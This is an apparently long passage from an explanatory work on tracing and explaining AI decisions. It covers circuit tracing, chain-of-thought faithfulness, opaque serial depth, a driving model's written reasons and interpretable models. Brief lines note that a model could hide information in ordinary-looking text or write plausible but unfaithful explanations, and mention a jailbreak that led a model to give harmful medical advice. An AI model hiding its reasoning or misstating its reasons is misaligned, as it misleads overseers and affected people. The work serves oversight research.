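Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the method behind the Dallas example. A language model alternates between attention layers, which move information from one token's position to another, and multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process the information at each position much as the alarm's hidden units do. The researchers train features to stand in for the MLP layers. If $x^\ell$ holds the values entering layer $\ell$ and $y^\ell$ is that layer's real MLP output, the feature activations $a^\ell$ and the imitation $\hat y^\ell$ are

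$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\big(W^{\ell}_{\text{enc}}\,x^{\ell}\big), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W^{\ell'\to\ell}_{\text{dec}}\,a^{\ell'}$$

JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero. The sum runs over earlier layers too, because each feature in this "cross-layer" transcoder can contribute to every later MLP layer. Training minimises

$$\sum_{\ell}\big\|\hat{y}^{\ell}-y^{\ell}\big\|^2 \;+\; \lambda\sum_{\ell}\sum_{i}\tanh\!\big(c\,\|W^{\ell}_{\text{dec},i}\|\,a^{\ell}_i\big)$$

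The first term penalizes bad imitation, and the second penalizes active features. Because tanh levels off, the second term depends more on how many features are active than on how strongly. The constants $\lambda$ and $c$ control how strongly this term favors few active features. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token. The replacement model is the original model with these features in place of its MLP layers.

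To explain one answer, the researchers run the original model on the prompt and save its internal values. They then build a copy of the replacement model for that prompt alone. The copy uses the same attention patterns as the original run, and an error term corrects any difference between its values and the saved ones. Its output matches the original model's exactly, but it may use a different mechanism to produce it. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the resulting graph shows what information moved between words but not why.

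With those parts fixed, the features affect one another in a simple, linear way. The graph has a node for each active feature, input token, error term and likely output. The edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ is the source's activation times its linear effect on the target:

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

The edges coming into a feature add up to its value before the cut-off, apart from any fixed offset.

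The alarm is small enough to trace without a replacement model. For the patient with both findings, each input has an edge of $1 \times 1 = 1$ into each hidden unit. The edge from $h_1$ to the score is $2 \times 1 = 2$, and the edge from $h_2$ is $1 \times 2 = 2$. The second hospital's additive alarm has no hidden units, so two edges of 2 run directly from the findings to the score. The nurse couldn't distinguish the alarms using "lactate 2, blood pressure 2", but could using these graphs. The first graph shows half the score passing through a unit with an offset of −1, which is active only when both findings are present.

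Real graphs can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so the next step is to prune them. The program takes the absolute value of every edge and rescales the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. If $A$ is now the table of these rescaled edges, the influence of every node on every other, along paths of any length, is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I-A)^{-1} - I$$

In the alarm, ignoring the offset, lactate has an influence of $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$ on the score through each hidden unit, for a total of 0.5. Pruning removes nodes that have little influence on the output. With the usual settings, it removes about nine nodes in ten and loses around 20% of the behavior explained, but it often leaves hundreds of nodes.

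A person then has to say what the nodes mean. The researchers read passages of text that activate each feature, check which output words it promotes, and group features that have the same role. In one prompt, three features responded to the word "digital" in different contexts, and the researchers grouped them because only the word's first letter mattered. Labels can be wrong even in arithmetic, where Ameisen and colleagues report making many mistakes, such as labelling a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9" as one for sums ending in 5. They caught these errors because they could run every two-digit addition and see exactly when each feature was active, but no such complete test exists for a feature labelled "suspicious transaction".

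Up to this point the graph is a hypothesis about the original model, so the last step is to test it by intervening in that model. The researchers suppress a group of features and check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts. Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groups before measuring the effects. They give most weight to changes in the model's output, because their method of intervening guarantees some of the agreement between features.

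The strength of the intervention also matters. Ameisen and colleagues often set a feature to the opposite of its original value instead of to zero. Setting $h_2$ to zero did not silence the hospital alarm. Setting it to −1 brings the score to 0 and silences the alarm, but $h_2$ can never be −1 in normal use. A trail that records "suppressing this step changed the decision" should therefore also record how strong the intervention was.

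### A patient at thirty weeks

Lindsey and colleagues applied the method to a medical question. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the case of a 32-year-old woman, 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure was 162/98 and her liver enzymes were mildly raised. The question was which other symptom the doctor should ask about, if limited to one. The model's most likely answers were visual disturbances and proteinuria (protein in the urine), both signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy disorder that involves high blood pressure.

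The prompt never mentions preeclampsia, but features for it were active inside the model, including some that respond most strongly to the word itself. The graph runs from the findings to the possible diagnoses and on to the question:

| Stage | Active features |
|---|---|
| Findings | pregnancy, abdominal pain, headache, high blood pressure, liver abnormalities |
| Leading diagnosis | preeclampsia |
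| Alternative diagnosis | disorders of the gallbladder and bile ducts |
| Signs that would confirm the leading diagnosis | visual problems, protein in the urine |

The findings did not count equally. Pregnancy contributed most to the preeclampsia features, followed by blood pressure, and the rest were much weaker.

The researchers then suppressed the preeclampsia features in the original model. The features for signs that would confirm preeclampsia switched off, and the most likely answer became a question about decreased appetite, a common symptom of gallbladder inflammation. This is better evidence than a changed answer alone, because almost any strong enough interference will change an answer, but random damage seems unlikely to produce a sensible question about the second most likely diagnosis.

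Such a trace would show a doctor which diagnosis led to the model's suggested question and which alternative was also active. If she had already ruled out preeclampsia, she would know to disregard the question. A list of input scores might show that pregnancy and blood pressure mattered most, but she would have to guess which diagnosis the model had inferred from them.

Lindsey and colleagues warn against concluding from this one brief case, with its textbook symptoms, that models' medical answers can be trusted without a human expert. Their other examples are less clear-cut. One prompt describes a 45-year-old man with a month of fatigue, breathlessness on the stairs and ankles that swell by evening. The model suggests asking about chest pain. Features for heart failure were active and, as one would hope, received input from the swelling and breathlessness. But features for acute coronary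 syndrome (a sudden loss of blood supply to the heart) also contributed to the answer, and they received only weak input from anything the man had reported.

Asking about chest pain is an excellent choice in his case, because the answer helps distinguish the two conditions. The researchers could not tell from the graph whether the model had compared how likely chest pain was under each condition. It might instead have been responding to the danger of a heart attack. More generally, they say the model seems to use many rules of thumb in parallel, some more clinically sound than others. If so, even a perfect trace of some decisions would be a long list of partial influences, because no simpler chain of reasons would exist.

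### Newer ways to trace and label

Outsiders can now repeat this kind of work. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library that builds attribution graphs for popular models whose weights anyone can download. Neuronpedia, the website that displays the graphs, reports that researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind, have collaborated to replicate and extend the work. A hospital could trace such a model if it ran it on its own machines, but it could not trace a company's closed model because it never receives the internal values.

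Training a replacement model is expensive, and the result is only an imitation. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) goes back to the network's own neurons. The same researchers, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, explain how the method works. The model runs forward unchanged. On the way back, the program treats each cut-off as a fixed multiplier and computes an attribution for every neuron's activation $m$:

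$$\alpha(m) = m \cdot \frac{\partial\,\text{target}}{\partial m}$$

The target is the combined score of the five most likely next tokens, and the program keeps neurons that account for at least 0.5% of it. It calculates each neuron's share with gradient times input, this time applied to internal values. In the alarm, this method assigns 2 to each hidden unit, and these values add up to the score of 4.

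*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports that neuron circuits perform as well as sparse-autoencoder circuits with the same number of active parts, and that they reproduce several findings made with transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues had found neurons substantially worse than transcoder features, including on automated tests of how easy each unit is to interpret. These results could both be right, because the newer paper compares whole circuits and uses sparse autoencoders, not transcoders, for that comparison. A neuron circuit may explain an answer well even if some of its neurons are hard to interpret.

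*ADAG* automates the naming. For each neuron, the program measures which input words drove it and which output words it promoted. It groups neurons that are similar in both respects, and a language model writes a description of each group. A second model then predicts the group's measured scores from the description alone. On questions about state capitals, the automatic descriptions predicted the input scores about as well as human labels did (average correlations of 0.77 and 0.78) and predicted the output scores better (0.81 against 0.65). However, the program writes several descriptions and keeps the one that scores highest, which gives it an advantage on this test. Arora and colleagues also report finding groups of neurons responsible for a "jailbreak" (a prompt that gets a model past its safety training) that had led a Llama model to give harmful medical advice.

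A good description should also predict what happens when someone changes the features. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, group features by how they respond to a handful of related prompts, then test the groups by swapping one entity for another inside a small Google model, Gemma-2-2B. For the Dallas question, their program sorted 458 of the graph's 1,182 features into eight groups. They then asked the same question about each of the other 49 states and tried to change the answer to "Austin". The automatic groups succeeded for 40 states and human-made groups for 38, while randomly chosen features never worked. The method did less well on some other subjects, redirecting 78% of questions about who wrote a book but only 19% of questions about painters. A swap counted as a success if any of several combinations of groups worked,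 at whatever strength the search found. The results are therefore better evidence that the labels are useful for steering the model than that a particular answer depended on them.

In *WASD*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) object that a neuron can contribute heavily to an answer without being necessary or sufficient for it. They look for the smallest set of neurons that keeps the model's output the same when someone rewords the prompt. On a sentence sentiment task, their method needed between one and two neurons on average and preserved the output 92% of the time. Fixing the top five contributors from an attribution graph preserved it 41% of the time. Two neurons would make a very short reasoning trail. But the method sets each neuron to 6.5 times the highest value it reached on the prompt and its variants, so it may show what can force an answer rather than what produced it.

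In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) extend tracing beyond text to image generators, which start from random noise and refine it into a picture over several steps. They trained transcoders that take account of the step and found circuits that helped explain systematic errors, such as an object keeping its usual color when the prompt asks for another. Annotators judged pairs of images without knowing which one the researchers had altered. At the same budget, interventions on features from the graph corrected the color more often than interventions on the target feature alone. Each graph explains one feature at one place and one step, not a whole picture. A car's vision network has a different job and design, so an engineer couldn't simply reuse these transcoders to investigate a crash.

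### Hours per decision

The published resource requirements come from different models, so they give only a rough idea of what a hospital or bank would need. Computing time is in hours on an H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip.

| Work | Stated cost | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Training a transcoder for a two-billion-weight model (Ameisen and colleagues) | about 210 chip-hours | once per model |
| Training one for a nine-billion-weight model (Ameisen and colleagues) | about 3,844 chip-hours | once per model |
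| Building a graph for an image generator (Mazur and colleagues) | about 40 minutes on one chip | every graph |
| Reading a language model's graph by hand (Birardi and Paulo) | about two hours | every prompt |

A bank that retrains its model would presumably have to retrain or at least update the transcoder too, but the human labour is the larger obstacle. Anthropic says that reading the graph for a prompt of only tens of words takes "a few hours of human effort". At two hours each, a lender that refused 1,000 applications a day would need 250 people working eight-hour shifts just to read the graphs. Automatic labelling could greatly reduce this work, but somebody would still have to check the labels in any case that mattered.

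The number of graphs also grows with the length of the answer. A graph like those Ameisen and colleagues build explains one output token. A single graph covers the decision if a model only replies "refuse", but if it first writes several hundred words of deliberation, the final word depends on all of them, and each has its own graph. Anthropic says that both the method and how people interpret its results will have to improve before they can handle the thousands of words modern models write while working through a problem.

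Tracing is much more affordable when it is done only for a single death or crash. A hospital that can replay an old alarm needs to build a graph only if someone asks for one, though it would have to keep the old model's transcoder as well, or pay to train one later.

In these studies, no hospital, lender or carmaker used the method. Claude 3.5 Haiku was a commercial product when Lindsey and colleagues traced it, but the pregnant patient was an example they gave the model, and no doctor was relying on the answer. They estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. An investigator might well accept that success rate after a fatal accident, but a bank could not use it to promise every refused borrower an explanation.

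## The view that the model can state its own reasons

A language model can write down its reasons for refusing each applicant, whereas a bank could not pay someone to read a circuit graph for every refusal. The bank would have the model write out its reasoning before it answers and save the text with the decision. If each explanation ran to a thousand words, or about six kilobytes, 1,000 refusals a day would take up roughly six megabytes. An auditor could search a year of these explanations for the word "postcode" in seconds.

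If the text were faithful, it would contain much that a list of input scores leaves out. It would give the considerations in order, perhaps the applicant's debts and then her short time in her job. It would list the alternatives the model rejected, such as a smaller loan, and why it rejected them. It would also include the evidence for each step, so that she could point out, for example, that the missed payment on line 40 was somebody else's. Whether models' stated reasons are faithful is a question for experiments, but part of the case for this view comes from how the networks are built.

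### Before the answer, after it, or from the inside

A chain of thought is text in the form of reasoning steps that a model writes before its answer. Each token becomes part of the input for the next one, so the text can affect the answer. *Critique of impure reason* (Sim and Chen, 2025), a review of medical language models, describes prompts that ask for intermediate steps. It also describes "tree of thought" prompts, which have the model develop several partial solutions, rate them and backtrack. A saved tree of thought would include the branches the model abandoned.

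An explanation requested after the decision is different, even if it reads the same. Suppose the refused applicant phones the bank and a clerk asks the model why it turned her down. The decision has already been made, so nothing in the new text can have contributed to it. The explanation is post hoc, even though the same model made the decision. If the bank has since replaced the model, the new one is explaining a decision it never made.

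Researchers have also begun to train models to put internal values into words. One technique, the natural language autoencoder (Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, 2026), works like a sparse autoencoder but uses text in place of features. For the hospital alarm, a good report on the patient with both findings would let a reader recover $h_1 = 2$ and $h_2 = 1$. Engineers could check the report against the correct values in the computation log, which they cannot do for an ordinary explanation. But if training strongly rewards text for carrying information about internal values, the words may become a code. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) therefore does not count heavily optimised text of this kind as readable.

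### Why a hard task needs the text

The strongest argument for relying on a chain of thought is based on the design of the transformer, which most current language models use. A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers. Attention lets it use internal values from earlier tokens, but a value from layer 10 can feed only into later layers, so a longer input adds hardly any sequential steps. To process a result from its last layer further, the model has to turn that result into a token, which then enters at the first layer.

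Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, credit this argument to Korbak and colleagues (2025) and make it precise. They break a network's computation into elementary operations, each with at most two inputs. The depth of a function $f$ is the length of the longest chain of operations in the shallowest circuit that computes it:

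$$\text{Depth}(f) = \min_{C}\;\max_{P \text{ in } C}\;\text{length}(P)$$

Here $C$ is any circuit of reasonable size that computes $f$, and $P$ is a path through it from input to output. The size limit excludes giant lookup tables, which would make any function look shallow. "Circuit" here means the whole computation, rather than the traced features of the previous section.

In the alarm as written, the longest path runs through $h_2$ and has 6 steps: a multiplication, two rounds of addition, a max, another multiplication and a final addition. But the score depends only on the sum $x_1 + x_2$. One operation can find the sum and a second can convert it into the score, so the true depth is at most 2. Nobody can search every possible circuit for a large network, so the published figures are upper bounds.

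Opaque serial depth is the depth of the computation between points that a person can read, such as tokens. For the largest of Google's Gemma 3 models, with 27 billion weights, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate a bound of

$$11{,}322 + 20\log_2 T$$

where $T$ is the length of the text in tokens. Doubling the text adds only 20 operations. If the model writes 1,000 tokens, however, and each builds on the last, the whole chain can run to more than eleven million operations, with a readable token about every 11,500.

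Suppose a task takes $n$ steps, each depending on the one before, and the network can perform at most $k$ of them between tokens. If $n$ is greater than $k$, the model must write down at least $\lceil n/k \rceil - 1$ intermediate results to reach the answer. For 24 steps and a limit of 10, it needs at least two.

The argument applies only if the $n$ steps are unavoidable. A nurse who adds up 24 hourly doses in order performs 23 additions, each dependent on the last. If she adds them in pairs, then adds those sums in pairs, and so on, she needs five rounds. Many tasks that take a person a long sequence of steps may take a network only a short one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that under widely believed conjectures some problems, including a standard form of planning, have no such shortcut. It would be very hard to show that a particular diagnosis or loan decision has none.

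A model can clearly make some medical judgments in one pass. In the case of the woman at thirty weeks, features for preeclampsia were active inside Claude 3.5 Haiku before it began writing its answer. If a doctor had made it write out its reasoning first, the text might have been accurate, but the serial argument would have given the doctor no reason to expect that.

Even for a task that requires text, the argument doesn't guarantee much. The two intermediate results could be bare numbers that don't show how the model got from one to the next. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a readable token is a snapshot of part of the computation and does not explain the method. They expect chains of thought to explain more because models learn from people's writing, which often lays out reasoning. They also concede that a transformer could, in principle, hide information in ordinary-looking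 text.

### Designs that let the model skip the text

The argument also fails if engineers add another path for results from late layers to return to the early layers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate how opaque depth grows for several designs, where $L$ is the number of layers and $D$ is the number of internal values per token. The last column gives a rough comparison for 40 layers and 1,000 tokens, leaving out the logarithms.

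| Design | Growth of opaque depth | Rough size |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | $L(\log T + \log D)$ | 40 |
| Recurrent network, which hands a state from each token to the next | $(L + T)\log D$ | 1,040 |
| Continuous chain of thought, which feeds internal values back in place of words | $L\,T_{\text{cot}}(\log T + \log D)$ | 40,000 |
| Lasting memory of unreadable values | no limit in these terms | no limit |

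$T_{\text{cot}}$ is the number of thought steps. A bank that bought a model with a continuous chain of thought might still receive a paragraph of reasons with each refusal, but the model could have done all its serial work before it began writing that paragraph.

Sheffield and colleagues, writing at the AI safety group Redwood Research, propose that developers track and report a version of this number. They count a token as readable if the model first learned it from material people can understand, the model's output contains only such tokens, and nobody has modified the model to treat them as a code for other data. OpenAI's chief scientist responded to concerns about the design of Astra, the company's flagship model, by saying that its computational depth was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". That is reassuring about how much serial work Astra can do without text, though it is the company's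 own statement.

The measure does not measure how legible the text is. Sheffield and colleagues still count tokens as readable after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, even if the chain of thought has become illegible in practice. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that this training has so far shaped chains of thought less than the original training on human text, but that much more of it could change that.

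### A written cause for each manoeuvre

Some driving models already write out reasons. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a paper from the chip maker NVIDIA, presents a model that takes in camera images and the car's recent motion, writes a short "chain of causation", and then plans a path for about the next six seconds. At an all-way stop, the model wrote that the car was stopping because of the sign and oncoming traffic, and that it had to yield to a black SUV and a white pickup in the intersection. In road tests, the whole process took 99 milliseconds.

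NVIDIA trained the model on a dataset of 700,000 video segments from recorded drives, with written explanations. To write an explanation, a human annotator watched the two seconds before a decision and noted what might matter, such as a pedestrian near a crossing. The annotator then watched the next six seconds, picked the car's decision from a fixed list, and explained it using only what was visible beforehand. This order was meant to keep hindsight out of the explanations. People wrote or checked about a tenth of them, and models such as GPT-5 wrote the rest from the video and the car's recorded path.

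After the model had learned to imitate these explanations, NVIDIA refined it with reinforcement learning. One part of the reward came from another model, which compared each new explanation with the reference and graded it from 0 to 5. A second part came from a simple program that translated the planned path into actions such as braking or steering left. The program gave 1 if these actions matched the behavior described in the explanation and 0 otherwise. The rest of the reward depended on how close the path was to the human driver's, whether it avoided collisions, and how smooth it was.

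None of these rewards tests whether the stated cause produced the path. The references are an onlooker's account of somebody else's driving. The matching program only checks that when the text mentions slowing down, the path slows down too, so "slowing for the cyclist" would earn full marks even if the planner had slowed for a parked van. NVIDIA reports that reinforcement learning improved the match between text and action by 37%, which is good evidence that the text describes what the car will do, but much weaker evidence that it explains why.

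The planner can also bypass the text. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains that it uses the stored internal values for the images, motion history and prompt as well as those for the written cause. The car could therefore brake for a pedestrian who does not appear in the text.

NVIDIA's comparisons suggest that the text is useful but not strictly necessary. The engineers measured the average distance between the recorded car's path and the closest of six predicted paths. For small models with route information, this was 0.794 metres with written causes and 0.834 metres for a version trained only on paths. In difficult scenes the distances were 0.868 and 0.994 metres, a wider gap. The serial argument therefore gives little assurance about the written causes in ordinary driving. It might be stronger in difficult scenes, though a gain in accuracy does not show that the task was impossible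 without the text.

The latest version, Alpamayo 2 Super, came out in August 2026. According to NVIDIA's *LLM Info*, its training used about 3.7 million written explanations. NVIDIA's sample code returns a path, a probability for it and the text, and the developer can save all three. The model can also answer questions about a scene and write structured explanations of recorded clips. By default it uses the car's later path to write these explanations, which helps produce training data but means they are written after the fact.

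NVIDIA compared the written reasoning of its driving model, Alpamayo 2 Super, with reference explanations for recorded scenes. The model scored 0.433, while OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-5.5 scored 0.502. GPT-5.5 was not planning the car's path, so a good score shows only that an explanation suits the scene, not that it reports what determined the path.

It is less certain what a car on the road will log. The Alpamayo models run in data centres, and carmakers use them to train smaller models for their vehicles. NVIDIA expects the first production cars with such models around late 2026 or early 2027. The carmaker presumably decides whether the smaller model also writes its reasons and whether the car keeps them. A faithful trace could be very valuable to an engineer investigating a crash. For example, "Pedestrian waiting at the kerb, so maintain speed" would show that the network had detected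 the pedestrian but not treated her as a reason to slow down. If the trace did not mention her, the engineer would suspect that the network had missed her but could not be sure, because the planner can bypass the text.

### A diagnosis with its reasoning

General-purpose language models can produce a similar record in medicine. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues (2026) gave ten commercial models the records of 539 past inpatients at a public hospital in Johannesburg, including laboratory results, scans and doctors' notes. The models returned a diagnosis, a list of alternative diagnoses and their clinical reasoning. Panels of two specialists provided reference answers for 300 of the cases, and three language models scored the outputs against those answers.

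Bassett and colleagues had no access to the models' weights or training details, but Sim and Chen describe the usual training method. Developers first train a model to imitate worked examples with reasoning. Then people rank several of its answers to the same question, a second network learns to predict their rankings, and the developers adjust the model to score well with that network. Training on people's preferences rewards explanations for being plausible, meaning that people find them convincing, rather than for being faithful. Sim and Chen also found remarkably few studies of how medical language models reason, since most studies test only whether the answers are right.

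The study saved one output per case, along with the fixed model versions and the standard prompt. A hospital that did the same could retrieve the diagnosis, the alternatives and the stated grounds for any patient. That may be more than it has now. Bassett and colleagues found that ward notes commonly lacked a structured list of alternatives and any explicit reasoning. But the reasoning in the saved output can be separate from the chain of thought that preceded the diagnosis. If the vendor withholds the chain of thought, the hospital's file contains only what the model wrote for the doctor.

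Scores for diagnosis and for reasoning had a correlation of 0.85. Good reasoning may have led to good diagnoses, or the models may have settled on a diagnosis first and then written reasoning to fit. The second would also produce a correlation, because it is easier to argue well for the right answer.

A faithful trail would be very useful to the doctor of the 45-year-old man with swollen ankles. The attribution graph did not establish why Claude 3.5 Haiku had suggested asking him about chest pain. The doctor could learn the reason from one sentence written by the model, provided that the sentence was true.

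## The view that high-stakes models should be built to be readable

If the doctor could read the calculation behind the model's suggestion, she would not have to wonder whether the model's explanation was true. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Duke University computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that hospitals, courts and lenders should use readable models instead of attaching explanations to models that nobody can read. She calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to follow or if its owner keeps it secret.

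### The case against explaining black boxes

By an explanation, Rudin means a second, simpler model that imitates the first. If the imitation were perfect, nobody would need the original. The hospital alarm is a case in point, because its two hidden units give exactly the same scores as this formula:

$$\text{score} = x_1 + x_2 + 2x_1x_2$$

Raised lactate adds 1 to the score, low blood pressure adds 1, and having both adds another 2. A hospital with this formula can discard the network's hidden units.

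Rudin gives the example of an imitation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time. One decision in ten then comes with a wrong explanation, and people who can't tell which ones are wrong can't trust either model. That conclusion seems slightly hasty, since a bank can run both models on an application and see whether they agree. The harder problem is that the models may agree for different reasons. COMPAS is a commercial score that United States courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in that model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that race is correlated with age and criminal history, so an accurate imitation can use race even if the original does not.

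This part of the argument doesn't cover counterfactuals and circuit traces, which are meant to be true statements about single decisions. "With normal lactate, the alarm would not have sounded" is entirely true of the hospital's network, but nobody could use that sentence in place of the network. Rudin objects to counterfactuals on other grounds, one of which is that officials often have to combine a score with facts outside the database. For example, a judge needs to know that COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime before deciding how much weight to add for it.

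Rudin's remaining premise is that readable models are often just as accurate, at least when the data come in meaningful columns such as income or number of arrests. In her work on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance on a fixed dataset. Reading the models helped more, because it revealed mistakes in the data that the team could then fix. She also gives a theoretical reason. Let $f^*$ be the most accurate model anyone has found. The "Rashomon set" contains every model that is nearly as good:

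$$R(\varepsilon) = \{\, f : \text{error}(f) \le \text{error}(f^*) + \varepsilon \,\}$$

Limited data usually can't single out one best model, so the set of models with similar accuracy may be large. Rudin argues that a large and varied set probably contains a simple model.

Two models in the set may be equally accurate overall but give different decisions on the refused borrower's application. With a readable model, she could see exactly how her debts led to the refusal, but not why the bank chose that model over one that would have approved her.

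### Rules, points and curves

For tables of data, the simplest readable design is a short list of rules. An algorithm called CORELS searches for the list $f$ that minimises

$$\frac{\text{training cases that } f \text{ gets wrong}}{\text{all training cases}} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules in } f$$

With $\lambda = 0.01$, an extra rule must reduce error by at least one percentage point to be included. On data from Broward County, Florida, CORELS produced a model with just three rules. The model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. According to Rudin, its rates of correct and false alarms are similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, the chance that a form with 130 entries contains at least one error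 is $1 - 0.99^{130}$, or about 73%.

The reasoning trail is the rule that applied. For a 19-year-old man with no record, it would be "aged 18 to 20 and male". That rule is a perfectly faithful account of the decision. Many people would find it outrageous, but they can see what they are objecting to.

A scoring system adds up whole-number points instead. One that Rudin describes has five items, each worth plus or minus one point, and converts a total of $s$ into a risk of $1/(1+e^{1-s})$. A 22-year-old with two prior arrests, neither for breaking a local ordinance, gets one point for his age and one for his record. His total of 2, which he could check himself, corresponds to a 73% risk of arrest within three years.

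An additive model replaces the points with curves:

$$\text{score} = \sum_i f_i(x_i) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

Each $f_i$ is a curve the program learns for one input, such as risk against age, and a person can view it on a graph. The second sum covers chosen pairs of inputs. The alarm's formula has this form, with a pair term of $2x_1x_2$. The trail for one patient lists how much each curve and pair term added. Unlike SHAP scores, these numbers need no comparison group and are the actual terms of the calculation.

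### The asthma rule

The best-known argument for readable models comes from a mid-1990s project that estimated pneumonia patients' risk of death, partly to help decide who needed a hospital bed. Verma and Gill (2021) report the accuracy of two candidate models as AUC, the chance that a model rates a random patient who died as higher risk than a random patient who survived. A neural network scored 0.86, and logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs, scored 0.77.

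A third model, made of rules, was less accurate than the network but easy to read. It learned that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia. In AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Rich Caruana, who worked on the project, recalls that the team asked the doctors about this rule, and they thought the pattern was probably real. Caruana (2017) explains that people with asthma tend to seek care sooner, and that doctors considered them at very high risk and treated them aggressively, often in intensive care. The treatment worked so well that they died less often than the general population.

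Suppose that with ordinary care, 20% of patients with asthma and 10% of other patients would die, but that patients with asthma get intensive care, which cuts their death rate to 5%. In the records, the death rate is then 5% for patients with asthma and 10% for the others. A model that learns "asthma lowers risk" predicts these outcomes correctly, and it would also do well when tested on further records from the same hospitals. But if a hospital used the model's score to decide whom to send home, it would take away the treatment that had made the risk look low.

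Caruana suspects that the neural network had learned the same pattern, perhaps along with others that the rule-based model missed. The team used logistic regression because they could easily adjust its weight for asthma. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Koch and colleagues (2015) returned to pneumonia with additive models that include pairs of features. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) shows a similar repair to the curve for age, which was wrong above 100 until the researchers forced it to move in only one direction.

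The team might also have found the problem by keeping the network and computing input scores for asthma. Rudin accepts a similar point about a network that read chest X-rays and relied on the word "portable" in the image, which identified the equipment. She writes that an interpretable model "or even an explainable model" would have exposed this. Readable models have a clearer advantage for repairs. A doctor can flatten the asthma curve without changing the rest of the model. If engineers delete asthma from a network's inputs and retrain it, the network may pick up the same pattern from related inputs, such as prescriptions.

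### Networks with readable parts

Rules about individual pixels would mean nothing to anyone, so Rudin proposes that networks for images should work the way experts explain pictures to each other, by pointing to parts. In a prototype network, a special layer selects patches of training photographs that are typical of each category. For a new photograph, it measures how closely some part resembles each patch $j$, and the score for category $c$ is a weighted sum of these similarities $s_j$:

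$$\text{score}_c = \sum_j w_{cj}\, s_j$$

For one bird, the trail shows that its head, throat, feathers and belly resemble those of particular clay-colored sparrows in the training set. Rudin reports that these networks are about as accurate as the ones they were adapted from. The similarities determine the answer, but a deep network computes them, so it may match two patches that look alike to a person because of the lighting. In *FaCT* (2025), Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues make this objection to both prototype networks and the next design, because the part that extracts the concepts is still uninterpretable.

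A concept bottleneck model uses named findings in place of patches. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, split the network in two:

$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c})$$

In their medical example, $x$ is an X-ray of a knee, $\hat{c}$ is a list of ten findings that radiologists use, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and $\hat{y}$ is the severity of arthritis from 0 to 3. The second part, $f$, never sees the X-ray. One way to train both parts together is to minimise

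$$\sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(f(g(x_i)),\, y_i\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_C\big(g_j(x_i),\, c_{ij}\big) \Big]$$

The first term penalizes wrong grades and the second penalizes wrong findings. The training images therefore need labels for every finding.

A radiologist can correct such a model's readings by hand. Suppose $f$ is $0.8 \times \text{narrowing} + 0.6 \times \text{spurs}$, and the network reads narrowing as 1 and spurs as 2, giving a grade of 2.0. She sees that the "spur" is a flaw in the image and changes the spurs reading to 0, which lowers the grade to 0.8. The hospital can store the readings and grade from before and after her correction.

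When Koh and colleagues simulated this on real X-rays, replacing two findings with their true values reduced the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The replacements came from labels already in the dataset, mostly by one radiologist, so the simulation does not show that a doctor at work would do as well. For knees, $f$ was a small three-layer network rather than a weighted sum, so a reader of the trail would see the ten findings but not a simple rule for combining them. Corrections helped less with a weighted sum, and Koh and colleagues did not know why.

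If a car's network had a bottleneck of this kind, the crash investigator could get an answer from its log. An entry of "pedestrian ahead: 0.95" would show that the network had detected the pedestrian and then discounted her. However, a driving network would need a concept for everything that matters on a road. Koh and colleagues mention that engineers can make up for missing concepts with a direct path from the image to the output, but then the network can respond to the pedestrian without recording her in the log.

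### Contributions that add up

*FaCT* does not use a fixed list of concepts. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues insert a sparse autoencoder into an image network, so that the later layers receive only the autoencoder's features. Because these features are part of the network, whereas those in circuit tracing only approximate it, the explanation needs no error term.

They also change the layers. Multiplying slopes by inputs overshot the alarm's score by 2 because of the offset in $h_2$. Layers in *FaCT* have no offsets. For any one image, each layer amounts to multiplying its input by a table of numbers, and a chain of such layers amounts to a single table. The score for category $c$ is then exactly

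$$\text{score}_c = \sum_k \tilde{W}_{ck}(U)\, U_k$$

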